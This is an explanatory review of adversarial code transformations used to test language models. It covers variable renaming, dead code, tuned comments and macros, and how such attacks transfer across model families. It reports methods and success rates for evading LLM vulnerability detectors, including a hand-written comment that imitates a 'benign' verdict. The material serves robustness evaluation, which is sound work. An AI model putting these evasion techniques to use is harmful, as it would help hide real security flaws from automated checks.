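# Do adversarial code transformations tuned on one model family work as general robustness tests?

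## Code transformations as tests of AI models

A semantics-preserving transformation changes a computer program's text or structure but not the output it produces for any given input. Programmers routinely make such changes when they rename a variable or tidy up a loop. Researchers also use them to test large language models, which now write, explain and audit software. A model that scores well on a standard set of coding problems may have worked out what the code does, or it may have relied on surface cues such as a descriptive name or a familiar layout. If its answers change when only the surface has changed, it is more likely to have relied on those cues.

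Many of the transformations used to test AI models on code are older than the models. Obfuscation, which makes code harder to understand while preserving its semantics, has a long history in the software industry. Companies obfuscate their products to protect intellectual property and make reverse engineering harder (*Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, 2026). Malware writers do it to evade detectors. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes both uses. AI evaluations use the same rewrites to measure robustness. *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 146 studies, defines robustness as a model's ability to stay consistent and correct when its input changes slightly. A transformation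 suite is a set of transformations applied to a set of programs and used as a test.

### One function in four versions

The short Python function below takes a list of whole numbers and adds up the even ones. It resembles the running example of Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*

```python
def f(nums):
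    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
    return total
```

Renaming two variables gives a version that looks odd to a person and makes no difference to the computer:

```python
def f(nums):
    lamp = 0
    for river in nums:
        if river % 2 == 0:
            lamp += river
    return lamp
```

Next comes a branch that never runs, because no list has a negative length:

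```python
def f(nums):
    total = 0
    if len(nums) < 0:
        total = 50
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
    return total
```

The last version restructures the control flow. The plain loop over the list has gone, and a variable called `step` determines which piece of code runs next:

```python
def f(nums):
    total, i, step = 0, 0, 1
    while step != 0:
        if step == 1:
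            step = 2 if i < len(nums) else 0
        else:
            if nums[i] % 2 == 0:
                total += nums[i]
            i += 1
            step = 1
    return total
```

For a list holding 3, 4 and 8, all four return 12. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2024), in *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*, call functions like these functionally equivalent, meaning that any one can replace another without changing what the program does. No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent, so test designers use only rewrites that are safe by construction, then run the program's own tests as a check.

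A model that understands the function should therefore answer any question about its behaviour the same way for all four versions. The most direct such question is what the function returns for a given input, a task called output prediction. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska describe a case in which SemCoder, a small model trained for coding tasks, correctly predicted the output of a short function but got it wrong after a random string replaced the name of one variable. Renaming a variable also leaves a security flaw in place and exploitable, so security tasks can be used in the same way. In vulnerability detection, the model has to say whether a piece of code contains a flaw, and Li and colleagues also ask for the flaw's type and location. Other researchers use capture-the-flag problems, in which the model must exploit a planted weakness to recover a secret string.

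When meaningful names are removed from code, a changed summary is weaker evidence of a model's error than a changed output prediction. Programmers record their intentions in names, so a human reader would lose information too. In *When Names Disappear* (2025), Le, Pham and colleagues asked models to explain what code is for, with and without those names. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 87.3 out of 100 for its summaries of whole classes (bundles of related functions) with the names and 58.7 without them. One class implemented the game Minesweeper. Without the names, the model described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned the game. Its score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1 on solutions to programming contests, which mostly use one- or two-letter variable names anyway. Output can be worked out without meaningful names, but the researchers found drops in output prediction too, with correct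 first answers on one benchmark falling from 85.7% to 76.1%.

### Layout, data flow and control flow

Li and colleagues sort obfuscation techniques into three classes by the part of the program they change. Layout transformations change what a reader sees, such as names, comments and spacing, as in the version with `lamp` and `river`. Data-flow transformations change how a program stores or encodes its values. In the function above, one could replace the constant 2 with a longer expression that evaluates to 2, or keep the running total in a list instead of a plain variable. Control-flow transformations change the paths that execution can take, or seems able to take, through the code. Examples are the branch that never runs and the version with `step`, which uses a technique called flattening.

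Studies can classify the same transformation differently. Li and colleagues count turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop as a layout change, because the order of execution stays the same. Maveli and colleagues put the same rewrite at the far end of their scale, among pairs of programs that share behaviour but not syntax or control flow. Anyone comparing results by class therefore has to check which transformations each study included in it.

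Several of these transformations require the test designer to choose text, such as a new name for a variable, the wording of an inserted comment, or the contents of a dead branch. The place in the program that holds this text is the carrier. The designer has a great deal of freedom in choosing the text because it doesn't change what the program does, as long as it follows the rules of the language.

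### Fixed and tuned transformations

A fixed transformation is one the designer chose in advance, without looking at how any model responds. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) used such transformations to build a suite of 16 Python security challenges, each in 24 versions, and tested nine recent models on it in 13 configurations. The tool draws new names and inserted code at random. The models solved 98.0% of the original challenges, 97.3% after renaming and 95.1% after the insertion of conditionals that never run. Combining four kinds of insertion lowered the figure to 64.0%, and a third-party obfuscation program lowered it to 28.4%. The researchers chose challenges that several models could already solve, so that a drop in performance could be measured, but they did not choose the transformations for their effect on any model.

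A tuned transformation is one that researchers searched for or optimised to make a particular model fail. That model is called the source or surrogate model. A target model is one they then test the transformation on. The transformation has transferred if it succeeds on a target that played no part in the tuning. Often the source and target are the same model, so transfer is not tested.

Tuning a transformation means repeatedly proposing a change, checking how it affects the model's output, and keeping the changes that help the attack. The simplest form is random search. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method of this type, the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier, which picks a variable, picks a substitute from a large list of names, and accepts or rejects the swap based on the model's answer and confidence. The result is a tuned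 transformation because the model's output affects which random proposals are kept. If the method used a randomly drawn name regardless of the output, the transformation would be fixed.

Yang and colleagues' own method, ALERT, begins with a greedy search. It estimates how much each variable contributes to the model's correct answer, then renames the variables one at a time, from most to least important, choosing the new name that lowers the model's confidence most. If the answer has not changed after the last variable, ALERT switches to a genetic algorithm, which works on a population of candidate renamings, each a list of which variable gets which name. The algorithm combines parts of pairs of candidates, makes occasional random changes, and discards the candidates that lower the model's confidence least. It can find combinations of names that a one-variable-at-a-time search would miss.

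Gradient guidance requires more access to the model. Training a neural network adjusts its internal weights to reduce a measure of error, and the gradient gives the direction of the adjustment. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) instead held the weights constant and computed how changing the input would change the error. Because a variable name can't be adjusted in small steps like a number, they represented it as a vector with one position for every name in the model's vocabulary. They moved the vector in the direction that increases the error and chose the name with the largest value. Then they ran the model on the new program to check whether its answer had changed.

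The first two methods require only the ability to query a model and read its confidence, while the third requires its weights or those of a similar model. A tester without the weights can train an imitation on the original model's answers, tune the transformations against the imitation, and then apply them to the original. This approach, which Yefet and colleagues mention in a footnote, works only if the transformations that fool the imitation also fool the original.

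### Attack success rate

The usual measure of a transformation's effect is the attack success rate: of the cases a model got right on the original code, the share it gets wrong after the transformation. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, if *X* is the set of programs that model *M* classifies correctly and *x′* is the transformed version of program *x*, the rate is

|{*x* ∈ *X* : *M*(*x′*) ≠ *M*(*x*)}| / |*X*|.

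Suppose a model judges 200 functions and gets 150 right. After the transformation, it gets 45 of those 150 wrong, so the attack success rate is 45/150, or 30%. Suppose it also gets 10 of its 50 earlier mistakes right. The attack success rate excludes these 10, but accuracy includes them, so accuracy over all 200 functions falls from 75% to 57.5%. The same experiment can therefore be reported as a 30% attack success rate or a 17.5-point fall in accuracy.

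The denominator can also be much smaller than the test set. One model that Yang and colleagues attacked was right about 63.76% of the functions in a vulnerability test, so the count excluded more than a third of them. And a tuned transformation gets more attempts than a fixed one. A search that tries hundreds of names on a program succeeds if any of them works, so its success rate depends partly on how long the researcher lets it run.

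### From small code models to the question of generality

Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) gave this line of work its general form in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*. They acknowledged that earlier researchers had already shown that ordinary refactoring lowers the accuracy of code models. For testing, they contributed an adversary that searches all sequences of *k* transformations from a set list for the one that maximises the model's error. The adversary enumerates the sequences, leaving a hole wherever a transformation needs a name or a piece of text, and then uses the gradient to fill the holes, a step that came from Yefet and colleagues.

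The list had eight transformations, and the task was to predict a function's name from its body. The two models were seq2seq, which represented code as a string of tokens, and code2seq, which represented it as paths through its syntax tree. Both were very small by present standards. On one Java dataset, applying one tuned transformation per program lowered seq2seq's F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct name, out of 100) from 37.8 to 23.3, and code2seq's from 41.4 to 24.6.

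Ramakrishnan and colleagues also ran each transformation with random text in the hole, which shows what the tuning added. The figures are F1 points lost.

| Transformation | seq2seq, random text | seq2seq, tuned text | code2seq, random text | code2seq, tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrap the code in an error handler | 2.5 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| Add dead code | 4.0 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Insert a print statement | 2.7 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
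| Rename a local variable | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Unroll a loop | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Loop unrolling has no hole to fill, so tuning could not change its effect. For the other transformations in the table, tuning at least roughly doubled the damage, and the increase was far larger for renaming. The ranking of transformations by damage also depends on the model. Tuned dead code harmed seq2seq more than a tuned print statement did, but the print statement harmed code2seq more than three times as much as the dead code did. Two models are too few to show which pattern, if either, is typical.

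Yang and colleagues later tried ALERT, a renaming attack, on two somewhat larger models, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, which share an architecture and differ mainly in their training. In clone detection, where the model decides whether two pieces of code do the same thing, the attack succeeded 27.79% of the time on CodeBERT and 7.96% on GraphCodeBERT. In identifying a program's author, it succeeded more often on GraphCodeBERT, at 61.47% compared with 35.78% on CodeBERT. ALERT also took its candidate names from the pre-trained model underlying the one it was attacking, so the source model affected which names were proposed as well as which were selected. These rates measure how easily a search can find changes that fool a given model, but they do not show whether a program rewritten to fool one model would fool the other.

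Reviewing the field in 2025, Li and colleagues observed that earlier evaluations typically covered one or two models, which left it unclear whether the weaknesses were "model-specific quirks or generalizable vulnerabilities of LLMs". More recent attack studies test their transformations on several models. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) reports a renaming attack that misleads a range of code-search systems, and *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) describes text tuned once and reused unchanged on other models. It is still unclear why these attacks work across models. *Vulnerable Code Search* leaves the question to future work, and *A Small Leak Sinks All* (2025) states that the field has no comprehensive framework for predicting which changes will carry over from one kind of model to another.

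An attacker may only need a transformation that works on the target system. But a suite tuned on one model could mislead an evaluator who wants to compare models, because it could rank the others by how closely they resemble that model. The risk is greatest when the models come from different families, which are groups that share an origin such as base weights, training data or a developer. Does a transformation suite tuned on one family measure how well models in general understand code, or only where that family is weak?

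## What it means for a test to overfit to a model family

In statistics, a model overfits when it fits quirks of the data used to build it and then performs worse on new data. A suite of code transformations can likewise overfit to the AI models used to tune it. Li and colleagues therefore advise designers of new obfuscation techniques to check them across model families, sizes and metrics. Evaluators who use such techniques as tests also need a way to measure the overfitting.

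### The overfitting gap

The overfitting gap is the rate at which a transformation makes models in the source family fail, minus the rate at which it makes models in held-out families fail. A held-out family is one that the tester kept out of all tuning and selection. If *r* is the attack success rate, then

gap = *r*(source family) − *r*(held-out families).

A gap of zero means the transformation works equally well on the source family and on other families. A large positive gap suggests that much of its success is specific to the source family, although other factors can also cause one.

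Comparing attack success rates between models is fair only if the rates are calculated on the same programs. Each rate covers only the programs a model classified correctly before the attack, and that number can differ greatly between models. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong gave several models 5,000 vulnerable functions. Before any transformation, StarCoder2-15B flagged 99.04% of them and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B flagged 22.42%, so their attack success rates are calculated from about 4,950 and 1,120 functions, respectively. A tester can avoid this problem by using only the functions that both models flagged.

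The source and target models should also get the same number of attempts per program. If a search tries 100 names per program on the source model and the tester runs only the best one on the target, the source has had 100 attempts and the target one. The tester should finish tuning the transformation, then run it unchanged once per program on every model, using programs that played no part in the search. The source family's rate should also include models other than the source model. A transformation that works on one Qwen model but not on a larger one has overfitted to a single model rather than to the family.

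### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 100 candidate transformations, such as 100 wordings for an inserted comment. The average candidate makes models fail on 20% of programs. Each candidate's true failure rate differs from that average because of two independent effects, each with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A shared effect makes the candidate more or less harmful to all models, and a family-specific effect makes it more or less harmful to one family. Assume for now that the tester can measure every rate exactly.

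On family A, the two effects combine to a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 points. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning candidate makes family A fail on about 20 + 2.5 × 7.1, or 38%, of programs. Half of this 18-point advantage comes from the shared effect and half from the effect specific to A, because the two vary equally. Family B's specific effect is independent of A's and averages zero for this candidate. Only the shared half carries over, so family B fails on about 29% of programs, and the gap between the families is about 9 points. In general, if shared effects account for a fraction *s* of the variance between candidates, a fraction *s* of the winner's advantage carries over.

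A longer search makes the test harder for every family and widens the gap between A and B. With 1,000 candidates, the selected candidate reaches about 43% on A and 31.5% on B.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found both effects in tests of English comprehension. Each of 18 language models took a turn as the adversary. An algorithm removed the test questions that simple classifiers could easily answer using the adversary's internal representations. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%, so much of the added difficulty was shared across models. But the filtering hurt models related to the adversary most. A model that came from the same pre-trained model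 as the adversary almost always fell several places in the ranking and never rose.

Chance alone can produce this pattern. Suppose all 100 candidates produce a true failure rate of 20% on every model, and the tester tries each one on 50 programs. A typical candidate will make the model fail on about 10 programs, but by chance the highest of the 100 will reach about 17, or 34%. On new programs, that candidate's failure rate will fall back to about 20% on both family A and family B.

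In practice both happen at once. If the tester measures the candidates from the first example on 50 programs each, the winner typically shows about 44% during the search, 33% on new programs with family A, and 26% with family B. Of the 18-point drop from 44% to 26%, 11 points come from luck with the programs and only 7 from the difference between families.

### Four other explanations

A low score on a held-out family has several possible causes besides overfitting. Testing on new programs and retuning the transformations on the held-out family help distinguish between them.

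| Explanation | Source family, new programs | Held-out family, same transformation | Held-out family, after tuning on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to the source family | High | Low | High |
| Weak attack | Low | Low | High |
| Sturdier target | High | Low | Low |
| Target trained on the test's transformations | High | Low | Low for those transformations, high for others |
| Chance selection of programs | Falls to the held-out level | Same as the source family | Does not help to decide |

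In experiments by Sun and colleagues, one attack did poorly outside the model family it was tuned on, mostly because it was weak rather than because it overfit to that family. They tuned variable names on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and tried them on CodeAstra, a model specialised in finding vulnerabilities. The names hid only 4.72% of the flaws that CodeAstra had found. Names tuned on CodeAstra itself hid 85.41%, so CodeAstra is vulnerable to renaming. But the original names had already lost most of their strength within the Qwen family, succeeding 26.94% of the time on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, compared with 92.60% for names tuned on that model.

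OpenAI's GPT-5-mini looks more like a model that is harder to fool. Names tuned on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B fooled it 10.62% of the time. Names tuned on the stronger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B raised the rate only to 13.4%, and the researchers concluded that a weak source model did not explain the low rate. That is reasonable, but both source models are from the Qwen family, so the check cannot rule out overfitting to Qwen. Tuning on GPT-5-mini itself would be more informative, but its weights are not public. When a tester can tune on both families, it helps to swap which is the source and which is the target, then average the two gaps. If family B is harder to fool by a constant number of points, that difference adds to one gap, subtracts from the other and cancels out in the average.

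Training can also make a model look robust on one particular test. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, a 2025 survey of AI for code, describes training on transformed programs as the main defence against these attacks, but warns that the resulting robustness may not extend to new ones. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on examples of all five of their attacks, then tuned new attack text against the fine-tuned model. The success rate of text hidden in comments fell from 42.01% to 0.16%, so a test that used only comments would have made the model look very robust. But the success rate of renaming attacks rose from 43.49% to 89.56%, even though the training had included renamed variables.

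Readers can easily underestimate the effect of chance when a study reports only one run. Sun and colleagues tuned each text on a set of ten functions, and for renaming they repeated this with three different sets. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate averaged 31.1% with a spread of 11.3 points, compared with 43.49% in the single run in their main results. A ten-point gap between two model families could easily come from which ten functions were used for tuning.

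### Which family does a distilled model belong to?

Models in the same family usually share base weights, training data, a developer and a tokeniser (the component that splits text into the units a model reads). The models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released with its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 are an exception. DeepSeek made them by distillation, fine-tuning open models from the Qwen and Llama series on text that R1 had generated. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the Qwen models were fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples. DeepSeek's model card lists Qwen2.5-32B as the base of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and adds that the company slightly changed the tokenisers. That model therefore started from Qwen's weights, but DeepSeek developed it and trained it on R1's output.

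If a tester tunes a suite on Qwen models, it is unclear whether a Qwen model distilled from R1 counts as held out. Li and colleagues tested five R1 distillations and classified them by weights, listing them under Qwen and Llama. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) put the Qwen distillations in a group of their own. They also gave 32 open models the same 250 short prompts, recorded the 20 likeliest next words or word fragments for each prompt, and measured the similarity of each pair of models by how much their lists overlapped. For each of five R1 distillations, the true base model ranked first or second in similarity among 33 candidates. The distilled Llama's two closest matches were both ordinary Llama models, although the candidates included four Qwen models distilled from the same teacher.

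By this measure, weights have more influence than the teacher. However, the prompts mostly asked for facts, and the Qwen models differed from Llama much less on code than on Chinese-language prompts. Similarity on such prompts may not predict how a model handles transformed code. Li and colleagues found that the R1 distillations of Qwen and Llama were more likely than the ordinary versions to lose a correct detection after obfuscation, so distillation changes how a model responds to these tests.

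Findings differ on what else a teacher model passes on to its students. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes students that pick up a teacher's preferences, such as a favourite colour, from number sequences that never mention them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports a pre-registered test that found no measurable trace of distillation in how small models internally represent true statements.

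Shared training data can matter as much as shared weights. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, models trained separately on identical data had an average overlap of 0.48, against 0.39 for distilled models and their bases and 0.22 for models with no documented relationship. Models from different companies can also share training data. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) acknowledges that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Company labels are therefore a rough guide to behaviour. In *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a model's nearest neighbour by output belonged to the same documented family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

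It is easier to establish that one model descends from another's weights when the weights are public. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, developed a test that separates a model's fine-tuned descendants from models that only learned from its outputs. A tester choosing held-out models should be stricter and count a distilled model as a member of both its base model's family and its teacher's. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is then unsuitable as a held-out model for a suite tuned on either Qwen or DeepSeek-R1.

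A tester could find out whether a weakness comes from a model's original weights or from the teacher it was distilled from. The tester would tune a transformation on a distilled Qwen, then try it on ordinary Qwen, ordinary Llama and a Llama distilled from the same teacher. If ordinary Qwen fails most often, the weakness comes from the Qwen weights. If the distilled Llama fails much more often than ordinary Llama, the weakness comes from the teacher.

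### The sceptical argument

The case against using a tuned suite as a general test has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A general test must predict failure on models that its designers did not use to build it.
2. Tuning exploits features of the source model.
3. Other families lack those features.
4. So the score on a tuned suite does not measure general robustness.

One reply to the first premise is that a security test need not generalise if it protects a single system. For a test meant to be general, the better objection is that predicting failure can mean several things. A suite might overstate how often other models fail and still identify which programs are hard for them. *Vulnerable Code Search* offers some support for this. Its attack used one search model to tune code changes that would make the code look more relevant to a query. Across the pairs of source and target models in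 the study, the attack succeeded in over 95% of cases, and a larger gain on the source model generally meant a larger gain on the target.

Evaluators usually want to compare models, though, and the evidence for that use is less favourable. Phang and colleagues found that the ranking of models changed with the choice of adversary, even when they excluded models related to that adversary. They also found that filtering favoured questions on which human annotators disagreed. Such questions lower every model's score without showing that the models share a weakness, and a code transformation that accidentally broke the program could do the same. To defend a tuned suite as a general test, its designers would have to tune versions on several model families, confirm that the transformed programs still work, and show that the versions rank held-out models in the same order.

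Tuning may also find weaknesses that many models share, contrary to the second premise. If it mainly exploited the source model's peculiarities, text tuned directly on a target should beat text borrowed from another family. Sun and colleagues found several exceptions. On Llama 3.1 8B, comments tuned on Qwen succeeded 64.50% of the time, compared with 42.01% for comments tuned on Llama itself. They suggest that training across several models made the text more transferable, but this fits poorly with their set-up, in which the borrowed text was tuned on one Qwen model. For similar results on CodeAstra, they suggest instead that the search on the target got stuck at a poor solution. If that also happened on Llama, the difference in success rates is due more to the search than to the models. Repeating the search from many starting points would show whether it got stuck.

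A more direct test of that premise is to measure how much of the improvement from tuning carries over to another family. Sun and colleagues found that tuned comments succeeded 91.5% of the time, compared with 13.2% for random comments of the same length. The tester can run both kinds of text on the source family and on a held-out family, then divide the held-out improvement by the source improvement. In the worked example, the average candidate serves as the random baseline, and the ratio is 9/18, or one half. A ratio near zero would support the sceptic, and a ratio near one would mean that tuning had found mostly shared weaknesses.

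There is evidence that AI models make similar mistakes, which counts against the premise that other families lack the relevant features. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 349 open models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Sharing a developer added about 7 points to the rate of agreement and sharing an architecture added about 8, so most of the similarity was also present between models from different families. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports this trend.

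But those were ordinary exam questions, whereas a search looks for unusual inputs that do exceptional damage to one model. Two models can share most of their everyday mistakes and still respond differently to such inputs. We can only tell whether tuned transformations work on other families by trying them, and some, such as those in *Acoda* (2026), do.

The strong form of the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. It would follow if tuning exploited only weaknesses that other families lack, but a search can find shared and family-specific weaknesses together. In the worked example, the winning candidate's failure rate on family A overstated its failure rate on family B by 9 points, yet the candidate still harmed B more than the average candidate did. The failure rate on A alone can't be used to work out how much of the effect is shared. A rate of 38% on A is compatible with 36% on B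 if shared effects account for nine-tenths of the variance between candidates, and with 20% if they account for none of it.

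## Transformations tuned on one model and tried on others

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of transfer to large language models in *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*. They tuned their changes on a seq2seq model with 48 million parameters, trained to predict a Python function's name from its body. Starting with 1,000 functions the model had named correctly, they used its gradients to choose new variable names, print statements and dead code to make it fail. They then gave the altered functions to five much larger language models, which had to pick the right name from a list of 500.

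The source model failed on 44.8% of the altered functions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 failed on 29.5% of the functions it had originally named correctly, Anthropic's Claude Instant on 25.1%, Claude 2 on 23.0% and GPT-4 on 21.0%. Meta's CodeLlama failed on 53.3%, but it had named only 9% of the original functions correctly, so its rate is based on 90 functions.

Some of these failures may have had nothing to do with tuning. Zhang and colleagues did not try random changes of the same kind, but another of their results suggests how sensitive the models were to changes in the prompt. To test a defence, they instructed the models to remove dead code and print statements, and checked the effect on unaltered functions. Claude 2 lost 17.6% of its correct answers and Claude Instant 20.3%, nearly as many as they had lost under the attack. GPT-4 lost 8.2%. The instruction itself could have caused errors by leading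 a model to discard code that mattered. Even so, an attack success rate of 23% is weaker evidence of an effect from tuning if the model also loses 18% of its correct answers when only the prompt changes.

### Text tuned on a Qwen model

Sun, Oprea and Wong ran a more detailed test of vulnerability detection in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*. They pooled 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions from three public collections, removed duplicates, and asked each model to label every function as vulnerable or benign. An attack succeeded if a model flagged the original function as vulnerable but labeled the altered one benign. Refusals and garbled answers counted as resistance.

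The source model was Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. For each carrier (the place in the code where the text goes), the researchers used the model's gradients to search for a single string that would push its answers on ten vulnerable functions towards "benign". They then inserted that string unchanged into all the other functions. The string could become the new name of a variable, sit in a comment above the function, or go inside a branch that never runs. It could also go into instructions for the C preprocessor, which edits code before compilation. There, it was either part of the name of an unused macro (a shorthand that the programmer defines) or inside an `#ifdef` block, which the compiler skips unless a particular setting is on.

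Of the six target models, only Qwen2.5-Coder-32B belongs to the same family as the source model. The others were Llama 3.1 8B, StarCoder2-15B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, and CodeAstra, which is built on a Mistral model. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with the models ordered by how many of the 5,000 functions they flagged before any change. The averages in the last column are calculated from the other figures.

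| Target model | Flagged before attack | Variable name | Comment | `#ifdef` block | Macro | Dead branch | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.4 | 26.9 | 91.5 | 98.8 | 85.8 | 63.2 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0 | 34.7 | 64.5 | 99.0 | 96.3 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 31.1 | 65.5 | 71.6 | 42.4 | 19.1 | 45.9 |
| CodeAstra | 69.1 | 4.7 | 78.6 | 42.6 | 75.5 | 72.1 | 54.7 |
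| GPT-5-mini | 73.6 | 10.6 | 18.3 | 28.1 | 21.6 | 17.6 | 19.3 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 99.0 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 86.8 | 1.6 | 18.8 |

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was the easiest target only for comments, whereas overfitting to the Qwen family should have made it the easiest throughout. New variable names fooled it on 27% of functions, compared with 35% for Llama and 31% for GPT-4o. Differences that small could easily reverse with another string. When Sun and colleagues repeated their direct tuning of names on three of the target models, the success rates varied by 7 to 11 points. The results therefore don't establish that Llama is easier to fool with names than Qwen, but they also give no sign that the names overfitted to the Qwen family.

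The overfitting gap depends heavily on which model represents the held-out families. Averaged over the five carriers, the gap is about 2 points with only Llama and about 54 with only StarCoder2. With all five other models, it is about 31 points. These figures can't be compared with results on the source model itself, because the published results cover only the six targets.

The averages track how many functions each model flagged at the start more closely than they track model family. Models that flagged more functions were harder to fool, with only GPT-4o and CodeAstra out of order. This makes sense because the attack succeeds only by changing an answer from "vulnerable" to "benign", and a model that calls nearly everything vulnerable would be less likely to switch. In a separate check on 500 harmless functions, CodeAstra flagged 70%, about the same share as it flagged of the vulnerable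 ones, so its correct detections are weak evidence that it had recognised any flaw. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B flagged only 11% of the harmless functions. Six models are too few to establish the pattern, but Qwen's high average may be due more to how rarely it flags code than to its being in the same family as the source model.

The adversarial text did not depend on the wording of one prompt. When Sun and colleagues used a much shorter prompt without retuning the text, comments and `#ifdef` blocks still succeeded more than 97% of the time. Making GPT-4o's answers more random changed the success rates against it by at most a few percentage points.

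### What untuned text achieves

We can credit these results to tuning only if we know how untuned text would have performed in the same place. Sun and colleagues tried random variable names under the same rules and found success rates between 7% and 30%, depending on the model. In some cases, this range alone is enough to tell whether tuning made a difference.

- **Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o.** Their rates of 34.7% and 31.1% are above the top of the range, so the tuned names beat random ones. The advantage could be as small as 5 points on Llama and 1 point on GPT-4o.
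- **Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and GPT-5-mini.** Their rates of 26.9% and 10.6% fall inside the range, so the tuned names could have been better or worse than random ones.
- **CodeAstra and StarCoder2-15B.** Their rates of 4.7% and 1.3% are below the bottom of the range, so random names would probably have worked better.

Renaming with names tuned on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B therefore affects these targets much as a fixed transformation would. The tuned names fooled GPT-4o 31% of the time, but random names might have done almost as well, so that rate alone doesn't show that Qwen's weaknesses carry over to OpenAI's models.

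The results for comments are stronger evidence that tuning helps. Tuned comments succeeded 91.5% of the time, and random ones 13.2%. The 91.5% matches the result for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so the comparison seems to cover only that model, which is in the same family as the source model. Tuned comments also succeeded 64% to 79% of the time on GPT-4o, Llama and CodeAstra. Random comments could match those rates only if they worked several times better on those models than on Qwen, which is unlikely but easy to check.

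The researchers ran no such control for the `#ifdef`, macro and dead-branch carriers, where it matters most because the fixed text around the tuned string included words suggesting that the code was harmless. Macro text tuned on Qwen fooled StarCoder2 86.8% of the time, while no other text tuned on another model exceeded 4%. Macro text tuned on StarCoder2 itself did no better, at 85.3%. Since replacing StarCoder2's own tuned string with Qwen's barely changed the rate, the fixed wording is a likelier cause than the tuning. The wording can't fully explain the results for every model, though, because the same replacement lowered the macro rate on Llama from 96.3% to 65.5%.

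Untuned text can also work across model families. In another control, Sun and colleagues hand-wrote a comment that imitated a "benign" verdict in the required output format. It succeeded 55% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. They treat this as a separate weakness because it exploits the answer format more than the model's reading of the code. But it means that a high success rate on several families is not, by itself, evidence that a search on one model found something those families share.

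### Borrowed text against text tuned on the target

When a model's weights are public, a tester can also run the search on the target itself. Sun and colleagues did this for all five carriers on three models, and for variable names on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Each cell below gives the success rate of text tuned on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, followed by the rate for text tuned on the target.

| Target model | Variable name | Comment | `#ifdef` block | Macro | Dead branch |
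|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 26.9 → 92.6 | – | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7 → 43.5 | 64.5 → 42.0 | 99.0 → 99.0 | 96.3 → 65.5 | 59.8 → 86.7 |
| CodeAstra | 4.7 → 85.4 | 78.6 → 63.1 | 42.6 → 16.6 | 75.5 → 98.9 | 72.1 → 97.5 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 1.3 → 16.3 | 4.0 → 69.6 | 0.2 → 5.5 | 86.8 → 85.3 | 1.6 → 32.9 |

Direct tuning did better in ten of the sixteen comparisons, worse in five and the same in one. A large rise, as with renaming on CodeAstra and comments on StarCoder2, means the target had a weakness that the borrowed text didn't expose. Chance can't explain the rise on CodeAstra, where names tuned on three sets of functions averaged 80.7%, with a spread of 9.1 points. Chance could explain the small rise on Llama, where the average over three sets was 31.1%, slightly below the rate for borrowed names.

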